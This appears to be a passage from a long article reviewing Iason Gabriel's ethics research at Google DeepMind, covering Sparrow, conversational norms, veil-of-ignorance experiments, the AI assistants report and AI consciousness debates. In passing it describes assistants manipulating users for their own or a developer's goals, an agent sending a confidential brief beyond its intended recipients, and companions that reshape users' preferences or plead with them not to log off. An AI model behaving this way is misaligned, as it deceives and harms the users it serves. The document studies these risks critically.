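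Some harms don't show up in any single reply. A chatbot could obey the rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still hardly ever mention a woman when users ask about notable scientists. The researchers measured this kind of bias on a scale where 0 is an even balance and 1 means the model always favours the stereotype. On questions with too little information to answer, the average score rose from 0.05 before the reinforcement learning to 0.10 after it, even though rule-following improved. Both scores are low, and much of the rise seems to have come from Sparrow declining to answer less often.

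Sparrow also had a problem that Gabriel had raised in 2020 about treating rights as penalties. Its reward added the score for human preference to the average score for following the rules, so a reply that people liked enough could make up for a broken rule. The researchers wrote the rules after reading the literature and consulting experts, not through the kind of fair public process Gabriel wanted. They acknowledged that a legitimate system would need more say from users and affected groups. In 2025, Schuster and Kilov criticised the use of human ratings and written principles, both of which were still in use. Their objection applies to Sparrow too, since someone who disagrees with one of its rules has little reason to defer to the people who wrote it.

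### What makes a conversation good

*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) argues that removing a chatbot's harms one at a time won't necessarily make it beneficial or good at conversation, so designers also need an account of what good speech is. Its first author, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, was then a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh. She had also worked on the risk survey, and much of the paper was written during her time at DeepMind.

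They draw on pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean. Suppose a chatbot tells someone who is upset about politics to do whatever makes them feel better. A sensible listener knows this doesn't include bullying colleagues, even though the advice doesn't explicitly rule it out.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then distinguish five kinds of utterance, each with its own standard of success. A statement about the weather is correct if it matches the weather. Advice is good if it serves an end the listener has reason to pursue. An expression of anger seems to require a speaker who can be angry, a declaration of war requires authority, and a promise is good only if the speaker keeps it. They conclude that no single test of truth works for everything a chatbot might say, and that chatbots should usually avoid the last three kinds. Their advice about promises is somewhat dated, because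 it was meant for systems that couldn't remember or act on their promises, and some AI assistants now can.

For conversation as a whole, they draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who saw it as a cooperative activity with unspoken rules. Speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more, say only what they have evidence for, stay relevant and be clear. If a user asks when the next train leaves, a good reply gives a time supported by evidence and leaves out unnecessary details.

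What these rules require depends on the purpose of the conversation. In science, accuracy and evidence matter most, but the right amount of detail for a journal article would be too much for a school textbook. Scientists also make value judgements, such as how much evidence they need before calling a chemical toxic, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think a chatbot should be able to explain such judgements. In democratic debate, they put civility first, because it lets people who disagree treat each other as equals. In storytelling, literal truth hardly matters and a writer may want to break the usual rules.

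Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's work gives the philosophy behind Sparrow's rules and a reason to doubt some of them. One rule forbids claims to have feelings, opinions or preferences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are also wary of such claims but, unlike the rule, they would let a therapy chatbot say "I'm sorry to hear that" if this helps the patient and the patient understands what the system is.

One difficulty with their alternative is that someone has to decide what kind of conversation is taking place. Political satire is both creative and political, and a user who wants abusive text can always call it fiction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise that the categories overlap. They leave the question of how to weigh one ideal against another to further research and public discussion, so they give designers a good vocabulary for hard cases but not a way to decide them.

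### The veil of ignorance as an experiment

In 2020 Gabriel suggested choosing principles for AI from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people don't know what position they will occupy. Weidinger, Kevin McKee and colleagues tried this with 2,508 people in five online studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). Gabriel is the last of the paper's eight authors. Weidinger and McKee, the first two, deposited the data and analysis code.

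Each participant joined a group of four. Each member harvested trees in their own field and earned a bonus that grew with the harvest. Some fields had many more trees than others. An AI assistant would add to the harvest, and the participant chose the principle it would follow. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the people with the best fields, or it could help those who were worst off. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while others chose from behind the veil and found out afterwards. The other three members were computer programs, though participants in four of the studies thought they were people.

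Most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. The table gives each study's odds ratio, which is the odds of choosing this principle behind the veil divided by the odds among people who knew their field. For example, if 40 per cent of people who knew their field chose it, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 63 per cent chose it behind the veil.

| Study | Design | People recruited | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
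|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic task | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Basic task, larger sample | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Live video game | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B", with charts | 235 | No significant effect |

The two large studies are the best guide to the size of the effect, because the estimates from the small ones are very imprecise. In the fifth study, which gave no description in words, the veil made no clear difference, even though participants could still see from the charts who would gain.

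Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works by making people consider fairness. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the worst-off is likely to call it fair whatever their motive. The last two studies also fit the explanation poorly. In the fourth, the veil changed people's choices, but they didn't clearly mention fairness more often. In the fifth, they did mention it more often, with no clear change in what they chose.

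The researchers also gave participants a new field at random and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. They were most interested in people who now stood to gain by switching. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. This suggests that the veil produces lasting commitments, though part of the gap may come from who was in each group. Some people who knew they had a poor field presumably chose to help the worst-off because they would benefit, and would switch once they no longer did. The second choice was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping to their principle.

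This task is very different from real politics. Voters know roughly how rich they are and what they do for a living, so no government can put them behind a veil of ignorance. The participants chose alone and anonymously, with a harvesting bonus of at most £1.50 at stake, and never had to persuade anyone or accept defeat. All of them lived in the United Kingdom and had already completed at least 200 online studies. Their political views barely predicted their choices, which the researchers take as a sign that the veil could help people with different politics agree. That may be true for trees in an imaginary field with no history or owner, but people's politics could matter much more if the AI system belonged to a company or decided who received welfare payments.

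Participants also had only two principles to choose from. In some earlier experiments, people preferred a third, which guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixtures and repeating the work in other countries. They accept that experiments can inform the argument over which principles are fair but can't settle it.

Saffron Huang, the fourth of the eight authors, later led *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study of the values that language models express in real conversations. Unlike a choice made before a tree harvest, this kind of research can show whether a model follows its principles in practice, but it doesn't show which principles people would have chosen on fair terms.

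## AI assistants and the leadership of a research team

Gabriel's next large project was a 274-page report, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024). He led it with Arianna Manzini, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Geoff Keeling, his co-author on the 2025 paper about principles. In Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025), an edited interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he says the work took almost two years and began with the question of what would come after language models. He says the three of them asked economists, sociologists, privacy researchers and others to apply their expertise to a society with perhaps a million or a billion AI agents.

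The report has 57 authors, and all but five list a Google affiliation. The last author listed is James Manyika, who was an outside fellow of DeepMind's ethics unit in 2017 and later moved to Google. Gabriel and Manzini (2024) announced the report on the company's website on 19 April in *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*.

Gabriel and colleagues call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". They use evidence about current technology, its users and the institutions around it to reason about systems that mostly didn't exist when they wrote. They justify this by arguing that once the effects of a technology are certain, it is probably too late to change it much. They admit that many of their claims are conjectures, and recommend testing them through experiments and public participation.

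### Whom an assistant should serve

Gabriel and colleagues define an AI assistant by its function. It is an artificial agent that people talk to in ordinary language, and its job is to plan and carry out actions for a user in line with that user's expectations. A system with this job is still an assistant when it fails to meet those expectations. If it sends an email that its user would never have approved, for example, it is an assistant that has malfunctioned. The researchers also leave morality out of the definition, so that people who disagree about what assistants ought to do can still agree on which systems they are discussing.

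Gabriel and colleagues think alignment involves four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anybody.

| Who gains unfairly | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It manipulates the user to serve its own goals |
| Assistant | Society | It manipulates the user in a way that spreads misinformation |
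| User | Society | It lets the user dominate other people |
| Developer | User | It manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
| Developer | Society | It makes money but undermines valuable institutions |
| Society | User | It restricts the user too much for the sake of national security |
| Nobody | User | It breaks and harms the user |
| Nobody | Society | It treats people unfairly, to no one's benefit |

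The table never lists the developer or the assistant as the party that loses out. If strong privacy protections please users but deprive the company of valuable information, the product may fail commercially, but Gabriel and colleagues don't count that as misalignment. They leave out harm to the assistant because they assume that systems of this kind have no moral standing.

One of the report's examples is an assistant that books restaurant tables. Suppose 100 people in a town each ask their assistant for a table on Friday, and the town has 120 tables. If every assistant books one, everybody can eat out. But users like to have a choice, so suppose each assistant tries to book three tables and cancel two on the night. The first 40 assistants take all 120 tables, and the other 60 users are told the town is full. On Friday evening 80 tables come free, too late for most of those 60, and the restaurants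 lose money. The first 40 assistants did exactly what their users wanted. If one of them had booked only one table, its user would have lost some choice for the sake of strangers, and the next assistant in line could have booked the two it left.

Gabriel and colleagues call this kind of situation a collective action problem. Making each assistant more loyal to its user wouldn't solve it. A rule of one booking per person would solve it, but a wheelchair user who can't find out in advance which restaurants have steps might have a good claim to hold two tables. The word "disproportionately" doesn't settle which claims are good enough. The report's answer, as in Gabriel's 2020 paper, is that society should choose the principles through fair deliberation.

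Gabriel suggested to Fry that assistants could work within a coordinated system instead of competing for tables. Somebody would have to run that system, and if the developer did, its commercial interests could influence who gets a table.

In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (*Nature*, 2025), Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues propose, as a simple starting point, that an agent shouldn't do anything that would be illegal for its user to do. This rules out a lot, but it probably wouldn't stop an agent from triple-booking restaurants, and they accept that the law sometimes has gaps or is ambiguous. The law can still determine who pays for an agent's mistakes. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare, and in 2024 a tribunal held the airline to the offer.

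They also discuss how often an agent should check with its user before acting. For example, a lawyer might ask an assistant to circulate a brief for comments, meaning only among colleagues, and the assistant might send it outside the firm. Asking the lawyer first would prevent this breach, but an assistant that asks about everything saves no time. They recommend checks for high-stakes decisions, records of what agents do, and ways to correct mistakes.

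### Human-like design, disclosure and trust

An assistant that talks fluently is easy to use but also easy to mistake for a person. The 2024 report recommends that assistants always identify themselves as AI and never claim to have thoughts or feelings. It also recommends that they not pretend to have a body or a personal history unless someone has requested such a persona for a good reason. Developers could also limit first-person language, avoid human-like images and put reminders on the screen. For vulnerable users, the report suggests age limits, warnings after long sessions, and a safe mode that avoids high-risk topics.

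These measures have a drawback, because the report also predicts that warm, friendly assistants will comfort people and motivate students. Gabriel told Fry that there is a lot of evidence that AI companions can be good for people, and that how human an AI should seem depends on the context. He was firmer that an AI shouldn't pretend to be human.

Telling people that they are talking to a machine may not protect them very much. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) retell the story in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* to show how little it takes for people to respond to a machine socially.

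The report distinguishes trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its alignment, and trust in the assistant from trust in its developer. Someone who uses an assistant to compare insurance policies may be right to trust it to read the small print, but she should also ask whether the developer earns a commission on one of the policies. A friendly voice can make her more confident that the assistant is acting in her interest without giving her any reason to be. Gabriel and colleagues want trust to match the evidence, so they ask developers to explain what their assistants can and can't do, and outside bodies to check.

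Even people whose trust is justified are vulnerable if they depend on a service that a company can change or withdraw. In 2023 an update to Replika, a companion chatbot, reportedly devastated many users because their companions seemed less human, and one compared the change to a lobotomy. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues argue that developers owe a duty of care to users who invest emotionally or financially in their companions, and that developers should tell users how long a service is likely to last and let them take their data elsewhere.

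### Relationships that change what people want

Hannah Rose Kirk, the first author of the paper on human–AI relationships, worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and the UK AI Safety Institute. She and her colleagues argue that the user's feeling of being in a relationship matters most, and that whether the AI feels anything is largely irrelevant to how the user is affected. Character AI, a platform for AI companions, reported handling 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume.

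They draw on the psychology of human relationships for three features that make people feel this way: each party's behaviour affects the other, neither could be replaced without changing the relationship, and past exchanges influence later ones. A chatbot that starts afresh every time mostly lacks these features, while one that remembers its user has more of them. If it also handles the user's errands, the user has another reason to rely on it.

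This makes alignment harder, because the usual methods treat people's preferences as fixed and independent of the system. Suppose a man at first wants to spend half an hour a night with an AI companion. Six months later he wants two hours and rates the companion more highly than ever. It serves him very well by his new preferences but takes ninety minutes too much of his evening by his old ones. His old preferences aren't automatically the right standard, since people often come to value a friend or a hobby more than they expected. But if developers use only his latest ratings, they reward the companion for changing what he wants.

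Kirk and colleagues call for "socioaffective alignment", meaning attention to how an AI system behaves within the relationship it creates with its user. They propose judging that relationship by basic psychological needs. Psychologists often list these as autonomy, competence and connection with other people, so one could ask whether the man could cut back if he wanted to, and whether he still sees his friends. This is close to the idea of aligning AI with a person's interests in Gabriel's 2020 paper, and it has the same problem, because if the man says he is happy with two hours, someone else has to decide that he shouldn't be.

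It is also hard to say how common such cases are. Kirk and colleagues note that much of the research on how people respond to computers comes from single sessions, which can't show what happens over months. In *Nature*, Gabriel and his co-authors recommend longer studies, including randomised controlled trials. Gabriel had previously criticised effective altruists for relying too heavily on such trials, but they suit this question fairly well because researchers can randomly assign people to use an assistant or go without.

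### Living with disagreement about AI consciousness

The 2024 report set aside the possibility that assistants might matter morally in themselves. In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), the philosopher Adam Bales and Gabriel consider what happens when people disagree about it. They expect that some people may grow attached to AI systems and see them as conscious, while others find the idea absurd. They ask how a society could handle this disagreement well, even if nobody can resolve it.

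Their answer is continuing public deliberation, which could produce two kinds of agreement. One is overlapping consensus, an idea from Rawls, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, people who think AI companions can suffer and people who think they are mere programs might both support a ban on companions that beg users not to log off, the believers to protect the companion and the sceptics to protect the user. The other is a compromise that gives everybody something. If a company wants to retire an old companion, believers may want it to run for ever and sceptics may see no reason to spend money on it. The company could switch it off but keep a copy.

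Bales and Gabriel admit that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, and they look to mutual respect and "democratic hope" to keep it going. Their approach seems most promising while the stakes are modest. Someone who believes that a company is running millions of suffering minds is unlikely to settle for stored copies. The AI systems also have no say, although they have the most to lose if the believers are right.

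If developers follow the 2024 advice on disclosure and train assistants never to claim feelings, people can learn almost nothing from an assistant's denial that it has any. Claims to have feelings might not have been much better evidence, since language models learn to talk about feelings from human writing. The advice still seems sensible as protection for users, but developers who follow it shouldn't cite those denials as evidence that their systems aren't conscious.

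### The HEART team and the "first philosopher"

The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's 2026–27 programme, *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium*, describes Gabriel as a senior staff research scientist who leads the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team (HEART) at Google DeepMind. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he was a staff research scientist, one rank lower, in March 2022. He had the senior title by the time of the 2025 *Nature* article. In June 2026 his own profile gave his title as "AGI & Society Lead", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. This title may describe an additional role or a newer one, and Oxford may have used an older biography.

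A Google DeepMind job advert with a deadline of 8 November 2024, *Research Scientist, Humanity, Ethics and Alignment*, describes HEART's remit. The team tries to anticipate the wider effects of advanced AI, align it with human values and guide its design and release. It belongs to the company's responsibility research group and works with the research, safety and policy teams. Its members come from philosophy, political science, computer science and other fields.

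Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a start date for HEART or a full list of its members. The advert shows that the team existed by autumn 2024. MINT's undated profile still places Gabriel in the "Ethics Research Team" but already lists AI assistants among his subjects, so the new name probably came into use not long before the advert. One known member is Matija Franklin, whose profile on the MATS research training programme's site mentions work on guiding the design and deployment of AI agents. Franklin was one of the assistants report's five authors from outside Google, and was at University College London when it came out.

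In November, Faisal (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* that Henry Shevlin had joined Google DeepMind that year as its "first in-house philosopher". Shevlin, who came from Cambridge, is known for arguing that people may never be able to tell whether an AI system is conscious. The description can't be literally true, since Gabriel had worked there for about eight years and HEART had advertised for people with doctorates in philosophy. It probably refers to Shevlin's job title, as Gabriel has been employed as a research scientist and Shevlin may be the first person the company has employed as a "philosopher".

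### How much influence an in-house ethicist has

In September 2024, TIME named Gabriel one of the 100 most influential people in AI. Its profile of him, *Iason Gabriel* (2024), calls the report on AI assistants perhaps the most comprehensive look yet from inside a leading AI company at the limits that more autonomous AI should have. The profile also says, apparently based on what Gabriel told TIME, that the report will influence how Google designs its new systems and the rules for them.

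The profile also warns that Google has gone against its own advice before. In 1998 its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers and away from the needs of consumers. Google now makes most of its money from advertising. The comparison with Gabriel isn't exact, because Page and Brin were describing a university research project and nobody overruled an ethicist. But they had far more power over Google than Gabriel has, and the company still took up advertising.

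Documented effects of Gabriel's work on Google's products are hard to find. The clearest effect on a working system is in Sparrow, whose rules drew on the 2021 risk survey he co-wrote, but Sparrow was a research chatbot. When Google Workspace published his interview, the introduction listed new products that can act on a user's behalf. It didn't mention any feature changed because of the assistants report, though that would have been a natural place to do so. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that the report has had little effect, because advice inside a company can work without leaving a public trace, for instance when a team drops a feature before launch.

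Gabriel sees the work mainly as foresight. He told Fry that his team needed to know what was coming so that they could "reason backwards to make good decisions in the present moment". This is a reasonable case for having ethicists inside a company, where they can learn about plans while those plans are still easy to change. The advert describes HEART's researchers as contributing to planning, development and evaluation, but doesn't mention any power to delay or stop a release.

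His position also affects how others use his words. A Scientific American article on the dangers of AI agents quotes Gabriel on how they could free people from mundane tasks and presents this as part of "big tech's sales pitch". The report makes similar claims alongside long lists of risks, so he was probably saying what he believes. But readers can't easily tell how much of such a statement is a philosopher's judgement and how much is publicity for his employer.

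To Gabriel's credit, the report openly warns that commercial pressure may lead companies to design assistants that satisfy users' short-term preferences, even when this is bad for the users. It also counts manipulating users for the developer's benefit as misalignment. Critics can cite these standards against Google, although publishing them doesn't commit the company to meeting them. The DeepMind Institute, a newer platform for essays by Google researchers and others, tells readers not to treat its essays as Google's official view.

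No in-house team could on its own meet Gabriel's demand for a fair public process, and the report criticises developers for often choosing principles in private. HEART may well improve the principles Google chooses, but the public would still have no part in choosing them. The report therefore also calls for outside audits, regulation and public participation, which depend on governments and on how much access Google allows.
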